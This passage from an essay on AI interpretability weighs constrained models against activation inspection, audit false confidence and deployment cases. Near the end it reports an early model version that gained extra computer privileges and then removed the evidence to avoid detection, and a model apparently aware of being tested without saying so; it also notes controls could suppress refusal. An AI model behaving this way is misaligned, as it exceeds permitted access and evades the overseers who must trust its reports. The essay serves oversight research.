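A method protects people only if developers use it. Christiano and colleagues considered avoiding the vault problem by never building systems that choose plans people cannot understand, but they worry that such systems will be so effective that somebody will build them anyway. Every constraint that lowers capability has the same difficulty. A company that adopts one alone may lose customers to its competitors, though a rule that binds every company would remove much of that disadvantage.

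Constrained models therefore have the best prospects where the constraints have little downside, as with many tables of data. Weight-sparse language models need so much extra computation that they are very unlikely to become commercial products. Guide Labs claims that its models incur only a small penalty, which does not grow with scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that a growing penalty would make interpretability impractical for the largest models, where people need it most.

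Inspecting a finished model doesn't reduce its capability, so companies have less reason to avoid it, but it takes money and time. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so covering a whole transcript is impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Companies may pay for inspection anyway because it also helps them find faults. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, Anthropic used the descriptions to find training data in which somebody had translated the prompts but not the answers.

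The same incentive could make companies adopt tools too quickly. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* predicts that leading laboratories won't train on activations soon because of the engineering work required, but one commenter thinks that work would take a few days. Another commenter expects companies to use any method that seems to help unless somebody first proves that it hides bad behaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

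### Dangerous lessons and false confidence

Teaching people a model's concepts can do harm even when it succeeds, because a concept that helps a chemist design a medicine might also help someone make a poison. A company can change which questions its model answers, but it cannot make people forget a concept they have learned, and those people can teach it to others. Named controls can also be misused. If a reviewer can suppress a dangerous concept, someone with a copy of the model could strengthen it instead, or suppress whatever makes the model refuse.

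False confidence is probably the more common danger. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. An audit with a 15% chance of finding one, which never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The probability is still 8.6%:

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 0.086.

Ten failed audits would lower it to about 2% only if they were independent, and ten runs of the same tool tend to miss the same things. A report full of readable descriptions may reassure a reviewer far more than this calculation justifies. Natural language autoencoders also invent details. Anthropic checks these details against the original text where it can, but false claims about a model's reasoning are harder to catch.

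### A medical score, a discovery system and a general-purpose agent

A constrained model is the natural choice for a medical score that adds up points for age, blood pressure and a few test results. The task is narrow, the inputs already have names, and a reviewer can read the entire calculation. It is much harder to show that a language model doing the same job is unbiased. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that changing concepts inside such models often revealed substantial bias in high-stakes predictions where tests of inputs and outputs showed little. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditor looked for biases that researchers had planted in clinical models. The auditor's success depended heavily on the type of bias, with race the easiest to find and age the hardest. A hospital has little reason to accept this uncertainty unless the language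 model is clearly more accurate.

Limiting a scientific discovery system to known concepts could defeat its purpose. Goodfire, which wants to learn new science from models, cites its own work on Alzheimer's disease and the AlphaZero study. Teaching is safer here than in most settings because researchers can test a lesson without trusting the system. A false claim about a protein should fail in the laboratory, and a proof checker will reject a bad proof. These checks do not reveal what the system left out, and they are weaker if the system also controls the instruments, as in the vault example. The more serious danger may be a lesson that is true but harmful, so reviewers need to decide before the teaching starts who may receive it.

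A general-purpose agent is the hardest case because it works on too many subjects for any list of concepts to be complete, people often can't check its results, and it may behave differently when it is being tested. On a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, descriptions of its activations suggested that it was aware of the test in 16% of cases, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use, although Claude never mentioned the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but this doesn't show what the model believes.

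Inspection has already revealed things that agents did not report in their own accounts. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations characterized the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. A reviewer could reasonably act on such a finding after confirming it by other means. Finding nothing would justify much less, so the decision to release an agent has to depend mainly on what it could do if the reviewer is wrong, such as which files, accounts and machines it can reach.
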